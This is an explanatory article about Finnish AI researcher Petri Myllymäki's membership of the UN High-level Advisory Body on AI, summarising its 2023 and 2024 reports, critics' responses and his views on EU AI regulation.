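# Petri Myllymäki and the UN advisory body on AI: the report "Governing AI for Humanity" and what followed

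## What was the UN's advisory body on AI, and what was Myllymäki's place on it?

The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body) was a temporary group of experts that UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened in October 2023 to recommend how countries could govern AI together. It published an interim report in December 2023 and a final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. Petri Myllymäki, a professor of artificial intelligence and machine learning at the University of Helsinki, was one of its 39 members, and the only one whom the UN listed under Finland.

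### Myllymäki's career

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs find patterns in data instead of following rules written by a person. Myllymäki has worked on AI for more than 35 years. He earned his degrees at the University of Helsinki, finishing his doctorate in 1995, and the university's *Curriculum Vitae* for him credits him with over 150 scientific articles. His subjects include probabilistic modelling (describing uncertain data with probabilities), clustering (sorting data into groups without predefined labels) and information retrieval (the field behind search engines). He also co-founded six AI start-ups, including Ekahau, whose board he chaired from 2000 to 2004.

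Myllymäki had spent most of a decade running research organisations when the UN picked him. He succeeded Samuel Kaski as director of the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology (HIIT) in August 2016, according to Aalto University's *Petri Myllymäki new HIIT director*. HIIT is a joint venture of Aalto University and the University of Helsinki that funds and supports computing research at both. He was also vice-director of the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), a nationwide community of AI experts. According to FCAI's *For media*, the two universities started FCAI with VTT, the Technical Research Centre of Finland, and it has had the Research Council of Finland's flagship status since 2019. His main post outside Finland was in ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers, where he was a Fellow and sat on the executive committee as director of external relations.

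Myllymäki had already advised the Finnish government. In 2020 Sirpa Paatero, Finland's minister of local government, set up an expert group on AI and digitalisation under Heikki Mannila, the president of the Academy of Finland. FCAI reported that Myllymäki was a permanent member and that two of his FCAI colleagues joined as non-permanent members. He served until 2023, and in the same years he sat on the steering group of AuroraAI, the national AI programme. His University of Helsinki CV also lists expert work for several committees of the Finnish Parliament.

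Myllymäki no longer directs HIIT or sits on the UN body, though his University of Helsinki homepage, *Petri Myllymäki, Ph.D., Docent of Computer Science*, still lists both roles as current. Juho Rousu of Aalto University has directed HIIT since 1 January 2026. It is hard to confirm whether Myllymäki still directs ELLIS's Relations Area. ELLIS's *Organisation* page listed him in that role in November 2025, and a year later its *Petri Myllymäki* page listed him as a Fellow at the University of Helsinki.

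It is uncertain whether Myllymäki is still vice-director of FCAI. The latest dated mention of him in that role is in FCAI's *Even the digital world needs rules*, from December 2024. FCAI's eight-year programme runs only to the end of 2026, according to VTT.

### From a 2020 proposal to 39 members

The idea of an advisory body first appeared in Guterres's 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, according to *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. The UN issued a public call for nominations on 9 August 2023, with a deadline of 31 August, and people could nominate themselves. The internet rights campaigner Minda Moreira forwarded the e-mail about the call in *UN Public Call now open for Nominations to Global Advisory Body* (2023).

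In a letter, Global Partners Digital's *High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a group of civil society organisations welcomed the open call but complained about the three-week timeframe and about how little the UN had told them of the criteria and process for choosing members. The UN still received more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, and roughly one nominee in fifty got a seat.

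The complaint about process has more to it. Under the terms of reference, the Secretary-General selected the members from two pools, the nominations of member states and the public call. Will Henshall (2023), in *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do*, an article for TIME, gave a more practical account. A senior UN official had told journalists that the office of the Secretary-General's envoy on technology made the selection, with input from other UN organisations such as UNESCO. The envoy was Amandeep Singh Gill. His office also housed the Advisory Body's secretariat, and Gill's own name was on the member list. None of this is improper, but it put one UN office very close to a group that the UN presented as independent. The UN, ELLIS (2023) and Adra's *Prof. Petri Myllymaki joins High-level United Nations Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* all announced Myllymäki's appointment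 without mentioning who had nominated him. (Adra is the association behind a European public-private partnership on AI, data and robotics, and he was on its board.)

Some sources give 38 members and others 39, depending on whether they count Gill. An early version of the United Nations' *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* page gave a planned size of up to 32 experts. The terms of reference raised this to 38, plus a "member Secretary". When Guterres announced the group on 26 October 2023, the list in the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) had 39 names. Gill's was the only one without a country beside it, so he was presumably the secretary. The final report lists the same 39 people, although the group is sometimes described as having grown.

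The members came from 33 countries. Going by the job titles on the UN's list, about 15 of them worked mainly at universities or research institutes. Myllymäki was one of these, as were Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton, Virginia Dignum of Umeå University, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich, the other ELLIS Fellow on the Advisory Body. Members from government included Omar Sultan Al Olama, the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates, Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and He Ruimin, Singapore's chief AI officer. Several members came from companies, including James Manyika of Google-Alphabet, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft and Hiroaki Kitano of Sony. Other members included campaigners and funders, such as Nighat Dad of Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation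 and Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and a Franciscan friar, Paolo Benanti.

Executives of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were helping to write advice on how the world should govern their own companies' products. Henshall reported that when journalists raised conflicts of interest before the launch, the UN official answered that "impartiality will come about organically" from bringing together people with different interests. The terms of reference called for balance by gender, age, region and expertise, but they contain no rule on disclosing interests or stepping aside from a discussion. Myllymäki also had business ties through his start-ups, though on a far smaller scale than a Google vice-president's.

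Artigas and Manyika co-chaired the Advisory Body, and Ian Bremmer of the consultancy Eurasia Group and Marietje Schaake of Stanford University were its co-rapporteurs. The final report's member list gives no office for Myllymäki. The terms of reference also provided for an executive committee and allowed working groups on particular topics, but the list does not show who sat on them.

### Mandate, powers and timetable

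The job was to analyse the options for governing AI internationally and to make recommendations. For the first report, due by 31 December 2023, the terms of reference asked only for a high-level analysis. The second, due by 31 August 2024, could go further and set out in detail the functions, form and timeline of a new international agency for AI. Gill told Henshall that such recommendations could shape an agency if governments turned out to want one at the summit planned for autumn 2024. (In the end the members did not recommend creating it.)

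Guterres's terms also required the Advisory Body to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect current UN structures as well as "national, regional, and industry prerogatives". Other activity it had to avoid duplicating included the British government's upcoming AI Safety Summit and the code of conduct for AI that the G7 countries were preparing. Donors funded the body, outside the regular UN budget.

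The Advisory Body could not oblige anyone to do anything. Emma Farge, a Reuters reporter, asked about this at a press conference in Geneva on 27 August 2024 (United Nations, *Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology*, 2024, recording). Artigas replied that the members were consultants to the Secretary-General, who would decide whether to turn their advice into a formal proposal to member states. Her colleague Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, a lecturer at Cheikh Hamidou Kane Digital University in Senegal, added that each state would choose for itself what to take into account.

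Two other parts of the UN therefore mattered more than the Advisory Body for what happened next:

- The Secretary-General can appoint advisers and put proposals and candidates before the member states, but he cannot commit those states to anything.
- The General Assembly, where all 193 member states sit, can pass resolutions, create new UN bodies and appoint their members.

The Advisory Body had recommended creating the Scientific Panel, a group of 40 experts, which the General Assembly established in August 2025. Guterres then proposed the 40 members, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The panel also has a Finnish member, but it is Anna Korhonen, a professor at the University of Cambridge, rather than Myllymäki, according to UNRIC's *Anna Korhonen appointed for UN panel on Artificial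 Intelligence*.

The timetable was tight for a group this size, most of whose members had full-time jobs. They were due to hold their first meeting on 27 October 2023, the day after the announcement, and the interim report came out less than two months later. They then consulted for about five months, reaching more than 2,000 people by the United Nations' account, and produced the final report in under three months. They met in person three times, in New York, in Geneva in March 2024 and in Singapore. In Geneva they spent much of their time with UN agencies that already worked on some part of AI, such as health, intellectual property or technical standards. The final report came slightly late. Artigas told the August press conference to expect it on 19 September, just before the Summit of the Future, a meeting of world leaders in New York where governments were due to adopt the Global Digital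 Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation.

Member states were informed about this work more than they took part in it. Artigas said the Advisory Body's members had consulted independent experts while preparing the report and had kept governments up to date through information meetings. The Advisory Body took no part in the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, which ran in parallel.

### Reading a member's views from the report

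All members served in a personal capacity. Artigas, who had been a Spanish state secretary, said in Geneva that she did not speak for Spain. Myllymäki likewise did not represent the Finnish government, the University of Helsinki or FCAI, and the final report's wording does not commit any of them.

"Governing AI for Humanity", the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, does not fully commit Myllymäki to its contents. A short statement at the front says that the text represents "a majority consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point in it. The members affirmed their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings and recommendations (they presumably meant "unanimous"). It is therefore fair to say that Myllymäki broadly agreed with the report, but no single sentence or recommendation should be treated as his opinion, because he may have been in the minority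 on that point. Only his own statements can establish his opinions, and a later section covers them.

Two of the final report's annexes list events, but neither shows what Myllymäki worked on. One lists 47 consultation events between January and May 2024, from the World Economic Forum in Davos to a visit to Silicon Valley. The other lists 19 "deep dives", which were expert sessions on single subjects such as education, agriculture, children, health, and peace and security. Both lists give dates but don't name any Advisory Body members, and no entry mentions Finland.

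One event in the consultation list, a "Tech Summit Asia" in Singapore on 29–31 May 2024, is probably linked to Myllymäki. It looks like the same event as the Asia Tech x Singapore conference, whose speaker profile *Professor Petri Myllymäki* mentions his UN membership and lists him in a session on "Accelerating Responsible AI Sciences". But a place on the programme doesn't show that the Advisory Body gave him an assignment, let alone that he drafted anything.

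The members also had staff. UNU-CPR, the United Nations University's policy research centre, announced that its data scientist Eleonore Fournier-Tombs would be the Advisory Body's research lead, identifying opportunities and governance solutions in preparation for the final report. Some of the report's text may well have originated with non-members, and Myllymäki's individual contribution cannot be identified.

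## What did the two reports recommend, and what did critics say?

The Advisory Body's interim report of December 2023 set out five principles for governing AI and seven functions that international institutions should perform, but put off deciding which institutions those should be. Co-chair James Manyika called this a "form follows function" approach when he and other members met journalists in Davos in January 2024.

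According to the transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Secretary-General's joint press encounter with members of the UN High-level Advisory Body*, some members had argued that nobody would care about the report unless the group committed itself at once. Marietje Schaake disagreed. She thought it inappropriate to announce, after about six weeks of meetings, that they knew how to govern AI globally. Members also differed in outlook, Manyika said, with those from the global South (broadly, developing countries) tending to be optimistic about AI but worried about being left out.

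### Five principles and seven functions

Under the guiding principles in the interim report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, institutions should govern AI:

1. inclusively, by and for the benefit of all
2. in the public interest
3. in step with data governance and the promotion of data commons (pools of data that many people can use)
4. universally and through networks, with companies, academics and campaigners taking part alongside governments
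5. on the basis of the UN Charter, human rights law and other existing commitments, such as the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the UN's 17 development goals for 2030.

Ian Bremmer told journalists in Davos that the principles had been the easiest to agree on because they already existed at the UN. The members kept all five in the final report. They had arranged the seven functions by "institutional hardness", from studying AI at the soft end to enforcing rules at the hard end, and most of their later concrete proposals came from the soft end.

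| Function in the interim report | Nearest equivalent in the final report |
|---|---|
| 1. Assess where AI is heading, about every six months | A scientific panel with an annual report |
| 2. Make different countries' rules compatible, through a global framework that the UN endorses | A twice-yearly policy dialogue, without the framework |
| 3. Harmonise standards, safety and risk management | A standards exchange |
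| 4. Help people develop and use AI for economic and social benefit | A capacity development network and a data framework |
| 5. Share talent, computing power, data and open models | The same network and data framework, plus a global fund |
| 6. Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses | Panel reports on new risks and voluntary incident reports, with no emergency response |
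| 7. Secure compliance with norms | None, except as a task for a possible future agency |

The interim report also had a timetable that divided the functions into 15 tasks. The members thought six of these, including horizon scanning, would take 6 to 12 months to set up. They expected enforcement, verification and an emergency capacity with "off-switches" to take more than three years. The closest thing to this timetable in the final report is a list of first-year tasks for one small office. The members had called for new supervisory functions, but none of the bodies in the final report would supervise a government or a company.

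The consultations of early 2024 explain some of this. Some international and civil society organisations asked for an entity with "muscle and teeth". Others said that countries would need to agree treaties before anyone could enforce them, and that nobody had yet made the case for such powers over AI as a technology. Many people also asked for more on data, which became the subject of a separate recommendation.

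### Three gaps

In the final report the members described three gaps in how the world governed AI: in representation, coordination and implementation.

To measure representation, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI counted how many UN member states belonged to seven initiatives outside the UN:

- the AI Principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
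- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the G7 ministers' statement on AI (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration, from the AI Safety Summit in Britain (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial statement, from the next summit (2024).

Countries generally counted if they had endorsed the document themselves. Membership of the European Union or the African Union was not enough.

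Only the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) belonged to all seven initiatives, and no other country could have, because one of the initiatives was the G7's own. The 118 countries that belonged to none included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Only one of the 23 Eastern European countries belonged to none, and all 29 countries in the group made up of Western Europe and countries such as Canada and Australia belonged to at least one.

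The count also depends on the sample, and the members left out regional initiatives, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. The Assembly had adopted one of those resolutions unanimously, so a count that included it would not have shown 118 countries taking part in nothing. It is still fair to say that most developing countries had no part in the agreements the richest countries were making among themselves.

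On coordination, the members found a lot of activity but no overall plan. They listed 29 documents about AI from the UN and related organisations, none of them binding, and 27 general instruments that might apply to AI, 23 of them binding. No UN organisation had a mandate for AI as a whole. The implementation gap was partly a lack of follow-up, since most commitments were voluntary, and partly a lack of resources. None of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters was in a developing country, though the members acknowledged that this was a rough indicator because most high-performance clusters lack the chips that advanced AI needs.

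### The scientific panel and the policy dialogue

The first recommendation was an independent scientific panel, with 30 to 50 members serving unpaid and in a personal capacity. Governments could nominate people and experts could nominate themselves, much as they had for the Advisory Body. The panel would run for three to five years at first, and the Secretary-General could then extend it. It would have three products:

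- an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, showing where scientists agree and where they need more research
- quarterly digests on how AI could help with the SDGs
- extra reports when new risks or gaps in governance appear.

The panel would mostly collect and explain other people's research, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. The advisory body's members wanted it to narrow the gap in knowledge between AI companies and everyone else. But they gave it no right to information from the companies, so it would depend on what companies choose to publish and would find it hard to close that gap. In the interim report, the members had said that this kind of work should include arrangements with companies on access.

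The second recommendation was a policy dialogue held twice a year alongside existing UN meetings. In one part of each session, governments would present their national approaches, and in another, companies and civil society would contribute. The members suggested that one meeting a year could focus on opportunities and the other on risks. Participants would compare policies, look for ways to make them compatible and discuss the panel's reports. The members compared the link between the panel and the dialogue to the one between the IPCC and the UN climate conferences.

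Governments could also use the dialogue to voluntarily report serious AI incidents that had stretched or exceeded the capacity of their own agencies. This is the closest the seven recommendations come to risk monitoring. The members left open whether every country would attend every session or a rotating, regionally balanced group would attend some of them. They said the dialogue would not amount to global governance of every aspect of AI, which they called "impossible and undesirable" because countries' interests differ too much.

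### The capacity network and the global fund

Two more recommendations dealt with the AI divide, the gap between countries that can develop and use AI and those that cannot. The members drew on an August 2024 survey of about 120 experts from 38 countries on AI's benefits. Of these experts, 46 per cent thought AI was likely to bring major progress on the SDGs in richer countries within three years, but only 21 per cent of those who answered for poorer countries expected it there.

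The proposed capacity development network would link training and research centres affiliated with the UN, ideally with at least one or two in each region. The centres would teach public officials how to govern AI. They would also provide trainers, data and computing power to researchers and social entrepreneurs working on local problems, and run online courses, fellowships and sandboxes (controlled settings for testing systems). Expensive computers often stand idle, so the members wanted the centres to share them by the hour. They called the idea a "distributed-CERN", after the European physics laboratory where many countries pool money and equipment. They thought a Swiss initiative, the International Computation and AI Network, could help start it.

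The global fund for AI would pay for much of this. Governments, companies and foundations could give money or donate computing time, models and data. A board drawn from governments, business, philanthropy, civil society and UN agencies would oversee it. The members estimated the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including donations in kind. That was less than 1 per cent of private investment in AI in 2023. Existing funds provided far less; the digital stream of the UN's Joint SDG Fund, for example, had financed one project, worth $250,000.

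The members wanted "to put a floor under the AI divide", for example with small and medium-sized models that could train farmers in their own language. They did not promise poor countries access to the most advanced computing, which they said even the richest countries and companies struggled to get. This limited aim fits the $350 million budget. The members knew of a company in the global South that had spent $70 million on one three-month training run for a language model, so the whole budget would cover only five such runs. The larger doubt is whether donors would contribute. The members noted that private companies had given the Joint SDG Fund only $83,155 since 2017, but they didn't explain why companies would be more generous to a fund for AI.

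### Standards, data and the AI office

The members counted 117 AI standards that the main international standards organisations had adopted by mid-2024, up from three in 2018, but these organisations had no agreed definitions of words like "fairness" and "safety". The proposed AI standards exchange would bring them together with companies, civil society and people from the scientific panel. They would keep a register of definitions and standards, debate their quality and look for gaps, but the UN would not write standards.

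The global AI data framework would cover the data that developers use to train AI. A body such as the UN Commission on International Trade Law would start work on common principles, standards for recording where data came from, and model contracts. The framework would also promote data trusts, in which trustees control access to people's data on terms the owners set. The members said the framework would not create new rights over data.

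Finally, a small AI office in the UN Secretariat would report to the Secretary-General and coordinate the other measures. It would support the panel, organise the dialogue, help set up the standards exchange, match centres in the network with partners and draw up plans for the fund. Some of its staff would be on loan from other UN organisations.

The recommendations depend on one another. The panel's findings would set much of the agenda for the dialogue and inform the standards. The fund would finance the network, which would help to store and analyse shared data. If governments created only the panel and the dialogue, they would have a place to learn about AI and discuss it, but there would be no new money for the countries the advisory body's members were most worried about.

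### Risks and the expert survey

In both reports the members called a complete list of AI risks "a fool's errand". They instead sorted risks by who or what could be harmed, such as individuals, societies, economies and the environment. They argued that this shows governments who is in danger and who should answer for it, unlike a label such as "risk to safety". They were more direct about weapons than in most of the final report, writing that machines should not make decisions to kill and urging governments to follow up on a call to finish negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026.

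They also asked the UN technology envoy's office to survey experts. It received 348 responses from people in 68 countries between 13 and 25 May 2024. About seven in ten were concerned or very concerned that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. The shares who were concerned or very concerned about particular harms were:

| Harm | Share of experts |
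|---|---|
| Damage to information, such as disinformation | 78% |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from concentrated control of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by non-state actors, such as criminals | 72% |
| Discrimination, especially against marginalised communities | 67% |
| Use by states that harms individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% |

Fewer than half were as worried about AI systems taking unintended actions on their own, a category that included humans losing control of them, or about unintended interactions between systems. A majority were that worried about each of the other 12 areas.

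The survey is useful, but it can't show what AI experts in general believed. Invitations went mainly to people in the networks of the envoy's office and the Advisory Body, and to people they referred. Half the respondents were nationals of the Western group of countries, and many were experts in law or policy rather than in building AI. The 18-month horizon probably also lowered concern about loss of control, since many people who worry about it expect it to come later.

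### Why the members did not propose an agency

The members decided not to recommend an agency for the time being. In their consultations they had found little support among governments for an expensive new organisation, and they wanted proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year.

They also doubted the usual comparisons of AI with nuclear energy and aviation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) shares the benefits of nuclear energy with countries that promise not to build nuclear weapons, and it inspects those countries. This works partly because nuclear weapons need particular materials, cost a great deal and are hard to hide. The members expected AI weapons to be neither expensive nor hard to hide, and companies as well as states control the most powerful AI systems. Governments also cannot separate civilian from military AI as easily as they can with aircraft.

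They did list developments that could change their minds:

- the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state
- signs of "superintelligence", which they said did not exist in the AI of 2024.

An agency might then monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents, verify that countries were keeping their obligations and coordinate emergency responses. The members recognized that if governments wait for a threat to appear, the response may come too late. They proposed that the scientific panel watch for threats and left the decision to member states. This is the weakest part of their reasoning, because they gave no test for any of the three thresholds and did not make anyone responsible for declaring that AI had crossed one. Governments could therefore argue indefinitely about whether it had.

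### Objections and answers

Critics commonly complained that the interim report's principles were too general to use. Even the Partnership on AI's friendly response, *PAI's Response to the UN's Governing AI for Humanity Interim Report* (2024), stressed the urgent need to turn them into practical guidance. David Kaye, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, asked in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2024), for example, what a government should do under the third principle when privacy conflicts with the use of data for AI. The final report has no rule for this. The members suggested data trusts as a way to ease the conflict and otherwise left it to national law.

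Kaye also asked why compatible rules were the solution if concentrated power was the problem. Big companies benefit from having similar rules everywhere, but a country might have good reasons to be different. Joanna Bryson, who teaches AI governance at the Hertie School in Berlin, went further. In *AI Is Not a Unitary Actor*, a response to the UN's consultation that she wrote with her student Barbora Bromová, she argued that too much of the interim report put the interests of big technology companies ahead of national sovereignty.

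In the final report, the members answered that small companies in developing countries also suffer from inconsistent standards, and that countries may otherwise compete by weakening their rules. These are real reasons for some common minimum, but they don't show why a country that already has strict rules should bring them closer to its neighbours' rules.

Kaye found it puzzling that the members worried so much about concentrated power but never mentioned competition law. The final report did mention it, but only as a matter for national and regional authorities and a possible workshop topic. That is realistic, since the UN cannot break up a company, but it does little about concentrated power.

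Kaye got more of what he wanted on human rights. The members had not mentioned the UN's human rights office in the interim report. In the final report they included it in the work on standards and the dialogue and named it as a source of staff for the AI office, but they did not give it the central role he had asked for. Kaye had also criticised how little they wrote about AI's environmental costs. They later acknowledged the lack of agreed standards on AI's energy use, but none of the seven recommendations is mainly about the environment.

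Bryson objected mainly to the framing. She argued that AI is a collection of software techniques and digital services, not a single thing that acts, so it makes no sense to ask what "AI" will do or to look for a single way to govern it. She wanted the UN to ask how these technologies have changed what governments can do, and therefore what they owe their residents. The members never really answered this. They called AI an "amorphous" term when they discussed an agency, but elsewhere wrote about it as one subject. Bryson's argument is strong against a single agency for all AI, which they did not propose, but weaker against their concern about loss of control, because some systems do take actions on their own, and some experts in the survey already expected these to matter by 2025.

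She had also complained that the members ignored UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. In the final report, they recognised it as one of the few truly global initiatives and suggested that countries use UNESCO's method for assessing how ready they are for AI.

Critics mainly objected that the final report was too cautious. Global Partners Digital's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) described it as more of a "plug-in" than the ambitious plan the interim report had promised. The organisation, which had supported the members' work throughout, thought they had abandoned the principle that "form follows function" and were now filling gaps in a patchwork. It especially regretted the weaker emphasis on shared norms. The final report does drop the interim report's global framework, which supports this criticism. The members defended their approach as feasible, but a dialogue that only compares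 national policies may add little to an already crowded field.

Global Partners Digital also feared that a central AI office, probably in New York, would shut out campaigners, who could previously approach many UN bodies and forums. Commenting on the interim report, Kaye had called for civil society groups and technical experts to be accredited participants who could even chair meetings. The members proposed including civil society in the dialogue and on the fund's board, and said the AI office should consult it. They did not propose any chairing role for it, and they suggested that UN organisations lead the office's steering committee.

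Global Partners Digital also wanted the UN to establish risk monitoring and common standards before helping more countries get access to AI. The advisory body's members wanted to do these things at the same time, and they did not say which of the seven recommendations governments should carry out first if they were unwilling to adopt them all.

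## What has Myllymäki said in public about this work?

Myllymäki's fullest public comments on his UN work are in *Even the digital world needs rules*, an interview that FCAI published in December 2024. The setting was friendly, since he was FCAI's vice-director. He was already a well-known voice on AI in Finland. The AI Finland network and Business Finland had named him AI Opinion Leader of the Year that October, according to HIIT's *AI awards presented to Elements of AI course, Serendip game*.

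He also co-wrote, or signed for FCAI, several pieces about the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, between 2021 and 2023. They predate his UN appointment, but they explain his reasoning at more length than the quotations in the interview.

### His words and the interviewer's

Much of the FCAI article is the interviewer's own summary, including the statement that 119 UN member states belong to none of the large initiatives on AI governance. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI counted 118. The interviewer's examples of these initiatives were the G7's Hiroshima Process, the Global Partnership on AI, the series of AI summits and AI4Good. AI4Good is not one of the seven initiatives in the final report, which counted only initiatives outside the UN, because a UN agency runs it. Both differences are probably the interviewer's mistakes, and there is no sign that Myllymäki disputed the advisory body's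 count.

The interviewer also wrote, without quoting Myllymäki, that the Global Digital Compact included the Advisory Body's recommendations. This is misleading about the order of events. In April 2024, five months before the final report, David Souter, a consultant to UN agencies, told a Finnish audience that the compact's first draft proposed a scientific panel, a global fund and a yearly dialogue on AI, according to the transcript, the Finnish Internet Forum's *Global Digital Compact and WSIS+20* (2024).

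### Including everyone and getting things done

Myllymäki told FCAI that the Global South had been "very vocally present" at the Summit of the Future and did not want an AI divide. He said these countries have most of the world's people and "rightly want to be key participants and developers of AI products", not only customers and suppliers of data.

Myllymäki argued that building AI for everyone has to be an inclusive process, which made the UN "the natural choice". This is a good argument against leaving the matter to the G7, but it addresses who should take part, not whether 193 governments will agree on much or carry out what they agree.

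Souter's account of an earlier UN effort, the World Summit on the Information Society, gives reasons for both doubt and hope. Governments met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. In Tunis they agreed on "enhanced cooperation", which was meant to give governments outside the rich world a bigger part in running the internet, but some countries feel that nothing came of it. Souter said negotiators at such summits argue over every word and always end with a compromise. But he also thought the agreed texts had a lasting influence. For example, the summit helped make it normal for companies and campaigners to take part in talks on digital policy, which had been very contentious at the time.

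Myllymäki seems to value UN texts for a similar reason. He told FCAI that it should be obvious that AI must respect human rights, but that people need to keep repeating it in different contexts because this makes the message stronger. If he is right, a UN declaration can be useful even if it isn't legally binding.

However, his own examples of good rules were all EU laws. The EU could pass them because its member states have given it the power to make binding law, but UN members have given the General Assembly no such power over AI. Finland's foreign ministry was also more guarded about the UN than he was. Länsipuro (2024) reported in *Finnish Internet Forum 2024* that Aki Enkenberg, a senior adviser at the ministry, pointed to the rules that regions such as the EU were already building and thought the UN's best role needed careful consideration.

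The UN has since shown that it can bring people together. *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (Kawamori, 2026) describes governments, technology companies, academics and civil society groups preparing for the first Global Dialogue, two days of talks in Geneva. That supports Myllymäki's point about inclusion, but a two-day meeting is little evidence that the UN can change what governments or companies do.

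### Ordinary rules for digital life

Myllymäki thought the EU had done the right thing with the AI Act, the Data Act and its laws on digital services and markets. He said people had to stop pretending that "the normal rules of society" do not apply in the digital world, and that AI was disruptive enough for everyone to take this seriously. He hoped Europe could regulate "without harming innovation", but still wanted ground rules to create "an equal and democratic playing field".

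He had been more critical when the AI Act was only a proposal. The draft banned some uses of AI and set conditions for others that it classed as high-risk. In June 2021 Myllymäki signed a statement to the Finnish Parliament on behalf of FCAI. In it, FCAI supported the law's aims but objected that the law would cover only systems that met its definition of AI. For example, someone could build a social scoring system, which rates people on their behaviour, with very simple methods that might not count as AI.

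FCAI argued that no legal definition of AI could work, because the field changes quickly and people come to see older AI as ordinary software. Ordinary software can also be unreliable, hard to understand and beyond effective human control. FCAI therefore wanted the EU to regulate dangerous uses whatever the technology. It proposed defining an AI system as any computer system that someone can use for a banned or high-risk purpose.

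The draft treated access to "essential" services as a high-risk area, and FCAI also asked in the statement whether that included search engines, or social media for people who earn their living on YouTube. It asked who would set up the planned regulatory sandboxes and who could use them. FCAI warned that Europe would not necessarily become a more attractive place to work on AI if the law made development slower, more expensive or riskier.

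The Finnish Parliament's Committee for the Future's *Valiokunnan lausunto TuVL 9/2021 vp* (2021) lists Myllymäki among the experts who sent written statements on the proposal. In a book on AI from the Parliament of Finland (2022), the committee wrote that AI was difficult or even impossible to define, which would make rules about it hard to interpret. This is close to FCAI's argument, but the committee had consulted many experts and may have got the idea from someone else.

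By August 2023 Myllymäki was willing to accept a definition of AI. In Aalto University's *Next steps for the EU's AI Act*, he and two co-authors, Heikki Ailisto of VTT and Aleksi Kallio of the Finnish computing centre CSC, preferred the one that EU governments had proposed. It covered complex systems that used machine learning or methods based on logic and knowledge. The three also wanted the law to exempt research and non-professional use, and asked for quick, affordable certification so that small companies could cope. Accepting a narrow definition was practical so late in the negotiations, but it fits poorly with the 2021 argument, because a narrower definition leaves out more software that could do the same harm. They still recommended technology-neutral rules for the future.

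Myllymäki probably spoke about the Act again in 2024, while he was on the Advisory Body. Länsipuro reported that a "Professor Pauli Myllymäki" of the University of Helsinki raised the different interpretations of the Act at that year's Finnish Internet Forum. The university and subject fit Petri Myllymäki, and the Committee for the Future hosted the event. The first name may be a mistake, as Länsipuro's report also gives the date as 3 June, while the forum's transcript gives 3 April. The panel was discussing whether the EU's AI rules were already out of date, and Länsipuro did not record which side the professor took.

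### What the EU and the United States did next

The EU started to revise the AI Act less than a year after the FCAI interview. The European Commission's *tekoälyä koskeva digitaalialan koontiasetus* (2025), proposed in November 2025, was meant to make the Act simpler to implement and, among other things, postpone the rules for high-risk uses, which were due to apply from August 2026. The final text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *tekoälyä koskeva digitaalialan koontiasetus* (2026), followed in June 2026. By 3 August, the Finnish technology industry federation Teknologiateollisuus had included the changes in its description of the Act, *EU:n tekoälyasetus* (2026).

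The revision shows that European politicians had come to share Myllymäki's worry about burdens on developers. The Commission proposed the delay before the high-risk rules had taken effect, so the revision is not evidence that the Act had harmed innovation. It also left FCAI's main objection from 2021 unresolved. The Act still sorts uses by risk, as FCAI wanted, but it applies only to AI systems and general-purpose AI models.

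Myllymäki also told FCAI that "even the USA is slowly following" Europe. This had some basis in 2024, because President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety the year before and Colorado had passed a law on high-risk AI systems. But Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Congress had still not passed a law regulating the most advanced AI by early December 2026. Some states went further, including California, which passed a transparency law for developers of the most advanced models in September 2025. The remark has therefore been fairly accurate for some states but not for the federal government. The gap between the EU and the US may also have narrowed a little because the EU relaxed its timetable.

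### Culture, language and small countries

Myllymäki said the Advisory Body spent much of its time on human rights, respect for law and cultural values. "I wasn't aware that the right to culture is a fundamental human right," he said. He understood it to cover people's language, religion and values. He called it "a legitimate concern" that Californian companies might not respect issues that are social and political as well as technical. The interviewer, not Myllymäki, called the companies' position a "hegemony".

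He was correct that this right exists. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a UN treaty, protects everyone's right to take part in cultural life. But the treaty binds governments rather than companies, and the United States has signed but not ratified it. A small country therefore cannot rely on it to make an American company serve its language well.

Myllymäki answered that small countries like Finland should build local services in their own languages and cultures. He said AI needs more and more data, computing power and other resources, so small players "naturally need to be clever". He added that AI that needs less data and energy was central to FCAI's research. He was promoting his own centre, but he had made the same case before.

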